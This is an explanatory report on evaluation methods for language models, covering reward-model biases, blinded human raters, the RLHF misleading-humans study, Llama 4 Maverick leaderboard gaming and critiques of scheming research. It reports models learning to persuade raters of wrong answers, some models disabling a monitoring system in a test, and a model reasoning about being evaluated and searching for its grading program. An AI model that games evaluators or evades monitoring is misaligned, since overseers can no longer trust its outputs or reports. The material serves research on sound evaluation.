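Using several judges can cancel out biases particular to any one of them. Dubois and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large each judge the same five models, and all three ranked them in the same order. But Mistral Large gave itself a win rate of 45.5%, while the other two judges gave it 32.7% and 28.2%. Averaging doesn't remove a bias that all the judges share. *Helping or Herding?* (2024) found that combining reward models reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it.

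A reference answer gives the judge less to decide, but the GPT-4o judge in Su's study had one and still accepted wrong answers with tidy headings. The judges that accepted the single word "Solution" also had reference answers, and training on empty answers fixed the problem. Rubric Dropout slowed the decline in quality but did not stop it. These remedies are worth combining with a correction for a known bias, but researchers still need to check what the policy does next.

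### Auditing the new model's answers

After any correction, the developer should therefore repeat the search for biases on answers from the newly trained model. The original audit covered answers from before the correction, and training has since moved the policy towards answers that may have been rare or absent. Lamparth and colleagues' recommendations amount to the following procedure:

1. Train a policy with the corrected reward and another with the original one. A short run, or best-of-N selection, is a cheaper rehearsal.
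2. Compare the two sets of answers on length, confidence, sycophancy and any other feature that the reward model might favour, not just the one corrected.
3. Score both sets for quality with an evaluator that had no part in the reward.
4. Repeat the test with a policy from a different family, because the side effects depend on which features go together in that policy's answers.
5. Check how far the correction changed the spread of the rewards. Halving every reward has the same effect on training as doubling the penalty for drifting, but leaves the order of the answers unchanged, so a test of ranking accuracy can't detect it.

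An existing list of biases is a poor substitute for the second step. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy's automated search had confirmed ten biases in the Skywork reward model used in the length-penalty experiment, but stated confidence was not among them.

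## Blinding human raters and experimenters

Developers often ask people to check a model judge's decisions, but people can bias results too. The bias can come from raters, who score the answers, or from experimenters, who write the prompts, run the model and decide which results count. In the pig video study, it came from the students acting as raters, and in the walking-speed study it came from the experimenters. The usual remedy for both is blinding, which means withholding information that could bias the rater or experimenter.

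### Raters who did not know the model

Blinding does not make raters accurate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) did not tell raters which answers came from the RLHF-trained model, yet the raters made more mistakes on those answers than on answers from the model before RLHF.

They used two tasks with known answers. In one, from the QuALITY dataset, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five raters, including teachers, writers and students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide whether the model was right. In the other, from the APPS set of programming problems, a model wrote a Python program. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge it and could run their own tests. Raters earned more for correct verdicts, received randomly assigned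 questions and never saw the same question twice.

The models were small and dated from 2023 and 2024. Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model against two reward models in separate runs. One reward model was trained on people's verdicts on arguments about such passages, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because raters in a pilot study had relied on two or three simple tests. The table compares raters' verdicts on the models' output before and after training. The last column covers only questions that both versions got wrong.

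| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval (points) | Raters' verdicts that were wrong (%) | Wrong answers that raters accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

The models' true accuracy hardly changed, so almost all the extra approval was undeserved. The 58.5% error rate is higher than the 50% expected from tossing a coin to choose between two answers, but part of it comes from raters who answered "unsure", which counted as disapproval even when the model was right. In that run, errors rose by more than approvals did, so the raters also rejected more of the right answers.

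Raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so laziness doesn't explain the results. Between 71% and 90% of raters got worse, depending on the run, so the increase didn't come from a few gullible people. The trained model's arguments were more consistent and made better use of invented evidence. Its faulty programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the raters' own tests. One of them passed every test that a rater wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests but often failed the first test a rater tried.

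### A reward model without the passage

Other researchers later examined the study's code and concluded that the question-answering experiment was unrealistic. The reward models scored each argument without access to the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The model being trained received only about the first 480 tokens of passages that averaged 5,000. The critics used GPT-4o to judge whether the shortened passages contained enough information to settle each training question, and it labeled 88.6% of the questions unanswerable. Training under these conditions could make a model more persuasive, with little chance of making it more accurate.

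The critics first repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward model and got a similar result: the reward rose and accuracy slipped. In their runs, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time. They then gave both models the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 8B, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose above 70%, compared with about 50% in the original experiment.

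The critics had changed several things at once, so they also ran the new setup with the shortened passages. Accuracy stayed near chance, which shows how much the missing text mattered. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original decline must also have depended on the older model or its prompts.

The researchers replied that the flawed rewards were deliberate. They said they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have too little time to check a long article. They had not prompted the model to deceive or explicitly rewarded deception, and they noted that popular training software often shortens texts. The comparison with hurried people is only partly convincing, because the study's raters had the passage for three minutes and so had more information than the reward model. Shortening may be common, but a developer who noticed that it had made most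 questions unanswerable would fix it.

The human measurements still hold despite this dispute. The critics did not repeat the tests with raters, and nothing they found suggests that the raters' verdicts were recorded or counted wrongly. Blinded people accepted far more wrong answers from these trained models. The study is much weaker evidence that ordinary training on human feedback has this effect, or that the effect is usually so large. The programming result is better supported than the other two because its reward came from running the programs. The software cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but the critics doubted that this explained most of the effect.

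### The Maverick that people voted for

Chatbot Arena, since renamed LMArena and then Arena, also blinds its raters, who vote without knowing which models wrote the answers. When Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, its announcement, which Willison (2025) reproduces, gave a score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version". That version ranked second. The version Meta released publicly ranked 32nd a few days later, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

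LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, in which its answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. It dropped from second to fifth when the ranking was adjusted for style. In a statement quoted by Willison, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

The fall to 32nd makes the released model look worse than it was. As The Decoder points out, many models on the leaderboard had nearly the same score. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page ranks the released version 15th of the 101 models tracked at the time, on an index that combines many benchmarks. The two lists contain different models, so the ranks aren't directly comparable.

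Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports the interview. LeCun has said he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, so he may not have seen this himself.

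Blinding worked in one sense here. Voters chose the answers they liked, and there is no need to assume that they favoured Meta. The error was crediting those votes to a model that the public could not use and that wrote differently.

### Many private entries, one public score

The experimental Maverick was one of many versions Meta tested. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found 43 private versions from Meta, 27 on the main leaderboard and 16 on the image leaderboard. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard, and academic laboratories had none. As with checkpoints, publishing only the best of many scores favors versions that scored well by luck.

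The size of the benefit is in dispute. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives two inconsistent simulated figures, about 100 points from testing 10 versions and about 50 from testing 20. In a real trial, the researchers entered two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models ranked between them. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which makes that model and competes on the leaderboard.

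Arena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary amount of variation between versions. It estimated a benefit of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. If a model wins half its contests, the standard error after 3,000 votes is about 6 points, so the luckiest of 50 identical models would score about 14 points too high. With 1,000 votes each, the luckiest of 27 would score about 22 points too high.

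But these figures account only for luck. Voters can also like one version of a model more than another, and that difference will persist as new votes come in. The 38-point gap between the two Aya-Vision versions was about 2.2 standard errors, so at least some of it was probably real. Arena reasonably considers it good if testing helps companies find their best model, but the version that scores best may only be the one whose style voters prefer.

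Arena also said that its policy, published in March 2024, let any company test several versions, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. It also corrected a claim about the effect of training on its data. The researchers had raised a model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% by training it partly on Arena data, but they measured this with Arena-Hard's model judge, so the result is weak evidence of how people would vote.

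Willison was disappointed that the operators' first public reply did not address what he considered the main point, that companies can test dozens of versions and keep the lower scores secret. This encourages them to optimize for the leaderboard and deprives everyone else of evidence about how the companies' models are progressing.

The rules have changed since then. Under LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025), a company that had tested more than 10 versions in parallel got only a provisional score until the released model had collected 2,000 new votes. Arena's April policy (2026) applies a similar label to any model first tested anonymously. A company that offers a model on the site before its general release must also confirm in writing that the released version is identical, and Arena removes the model if the two differ. These rules address lucky scores and a repeat of the Maverick case,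 but they still allow companies to test several versions and see the results privately, so an outsider can't tell how many versions a company rejected.

### Nim and the trainers

Experimenters can bias a study before any rater sees an answer. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) draws a comparison with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Observers took this for a new phrase, but they recorded the most impressive combinations and had no good way to tell how often such combinations would occur by chance.

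Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, began as an enthusiast and named his chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky. He also recorded every interaction between Nim and the trainers. After many hours with the videos, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, giving away which sign they expected. Nim's 16-sign "sentence" was a string of repeated requests for an orange, with no grammar. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published. (Summerfield and colleagues liken this to Clever Hans, though they wrongly give the trainer's breathing as the horse's cue.)

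They see similar faults in research on AI scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that developers don't want. They argue that too many of these studies rely on striking transcripts, lack control conditions and describe models as if they had human motives. In one experiment, researchers gave models a goal, such as making public transport more efficient, and told them to achieve it "at all costs". The models then came across information that their developers wanted something else and that disabling a monitoring system would let them pursue the assigned goal. Some models disabled it, but they may simply have been following the instruction to achieve the goal at all costs. A control would present the same situation without that instruction, to show how much of the behaviour depends on it.

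One reply is that not every study needs a control. If a developer says that its model never disables monitoring, one genuine counterexample proves the developer wrong, just as one crash proves that a program has a bug. This is a good defence of searching for failures, but it doesn't cover claims about how often they happen or claims about why they happen, such as that the model is scheming.

Model researchers also have an advantage over Terrace, who had to film his trainers to find out what they were doing. They can save all the text a model receives, and a sceptic with access to the model can run the same test a thousand times. Any cue from the experimenter must be in that text, in the files and tools provided, or in the choice of which runs to report. Choosing runs can mislead the experimenter too. If a model does something alarming in 1% of runs whatever the prompt, an experimenter who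 tries 100 prompts once each has a 63% chance of seeing it at least once, and may then wrongly attribute it to the prompt used in that run.

Summerfield and colleagues accept that models could scheme and give several reasons to expect it. They say they want better methods because the risk should be taken seriously. Some later research is closer to what they ask for. For example, AISI, where they work, measured the rate of rule-breaking across all its runs.

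### Guessing what the study hopes to find

Psychologists use the term "demand characteristics" for cues that let subjects guess what the researchers hope to find. Critics of the 1971 Stanford prison experiment, for example, believe the students playing guards were cruel partly because they had worked out what the researchers wanted to see.

A language model may pick up such cues without any wish to please. Its training data include descriptions of safety tests, and reinforcement learning favours any reasoning that leads to a high score, including correct guesses about how answers are scored. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, and OpenAI compared versions of an experimental model from early and late in its capabilities training. The early version reasoned explicitly about being evaluated in 2.0% of runs and the late one in 20.6%. In some transcripts, the late version reasoned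 about whether the scoring would reward a refusal, or searched for the grading program.

This behaviour could come from a model with a hidden goal, or from one that has learned to guess what graders want and has no further aim. Removing the signs of a test would help to distinguish these explanations. The guessing should become rarer, while a model with a hidden goal should keep pursuing it, perhaps more openly. All the runs took place in settings that resembled tests, so they can't show which explanation is right.

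A prompt can reveal that it is a test without revealing which result the experimenter hopes for, so experimenters need to check for the two kinds of cue separately. To check for demand characteristics, which are cues to the hoped-for result, the experimenter can write two versions of the prompt that hint at opposite results. One might mention a worry that models are too cautious, and the other a worry that they are too reckless. If the model's behaviour follows the hint, the study has measured the effect of the hint. A simpler check is to show the prompt to a few people who don't know the hypothesis and ask them what result the experimenter expects. If most of them guess correctly, the prompt needs rewriting.

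### A protocol for a blinded comparison

A developer who wants people to compare an old and a new version of a model can take the following steps to blind both the raters and the experimenters.

1. **Fix the plan first.** Someone who will not score answers chooses the prompts, the number of runs, the main comparison and the rules for excluding runs or raters, before anyone sees results. Wen and colleagues dropped 10 of their 45 trainee raters for questions and 10 of 20 for programs after a practice round, for faults such as poor accuracy, carelessness or cheating. Because they did this before the main experiment, its results could not influence who stayed.
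2. **Hide the model and the condition.** Replace the models' names with a new random code for each answer, and remove file names, dates and sentences in which a model names itself. Whoever holds the key should have no contact with the raters. Anyone who decides whether to repeat a failed run should also work without the key.
3. **Randomise.** Assign answers to raters at random, and let chance decide which answer of a pair comes first.
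4. **Let raters check facts.** Give them the source text, a search engine or the means to run code, along with enough time to use it. If the study is meant to imitate hurried users, a short limit is reasonable, but the report should state it.
5. **Measure the raters' mistakes.** Mix in answers already known to be right or wrong, from both versions and without marking them. Then calculate separately for each version how often raters accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise as large as the one in Wen and colleagues' programming test, from about 30% to 48%, the study needs roughly 110 independent verdicts on wrong answers from each version.
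6. **Report everything tried.** List every version of the model, every prompt and every excluded run, including the versions that lost. If 27 versions took part, a reader needs to know that the winner was the best of 27.

Step 5 is the easiest to leave out. Wen and colleagues used blind raters and random assignments, and approval went up in all three runs. Without step 5, they would have reported a success, because only the known answers showed that the improvement was false.

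When checking facts is too expensive or a question has no known correct answer, the developer can include questions from the same subject whose correct answers are known. The raters' error rates on these may not carry over exactly to the other questions, but a large rise in errors is a good reason to distrust their verdicts on the rest.

### When the style gives the model away

Removing a model's name doesn't help much if its answers are easy to recognise. Anyone who had read a few of the experimental Maverick's long answers with emoticons could probably have recognised the next one. A rater who knows which style belongs to the new version may favour its answers as readily as if they were labelled.

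Testers can measure how well the blinding works by showing a separate group of people labelled answers from each version, then asking them to sort unlabelled pairs. If the group sorts more than 60 of 100 pairs correctly, the result is unlikely to be chance, and the style is revealing which version wrote each answer. Asking the raters to guess is less informative, because a rater who prefers one answer may assume it came from the newer model.

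A program can delete headings, bold text and emoticons without changing the words. Having a language model rewrite all the answers in one style would hide more, but it might also change their content. Experimenters can also recruit raters who have never used either version and show each only a few pairs, so that raters have less chance to learn which style belongs to which model.

A rater who doesn't know where an answer came from may still favor it for its style. Blinding removes the influence of a name or an expectation, but it doesn't remove whatever makes a wrong answer convincing.
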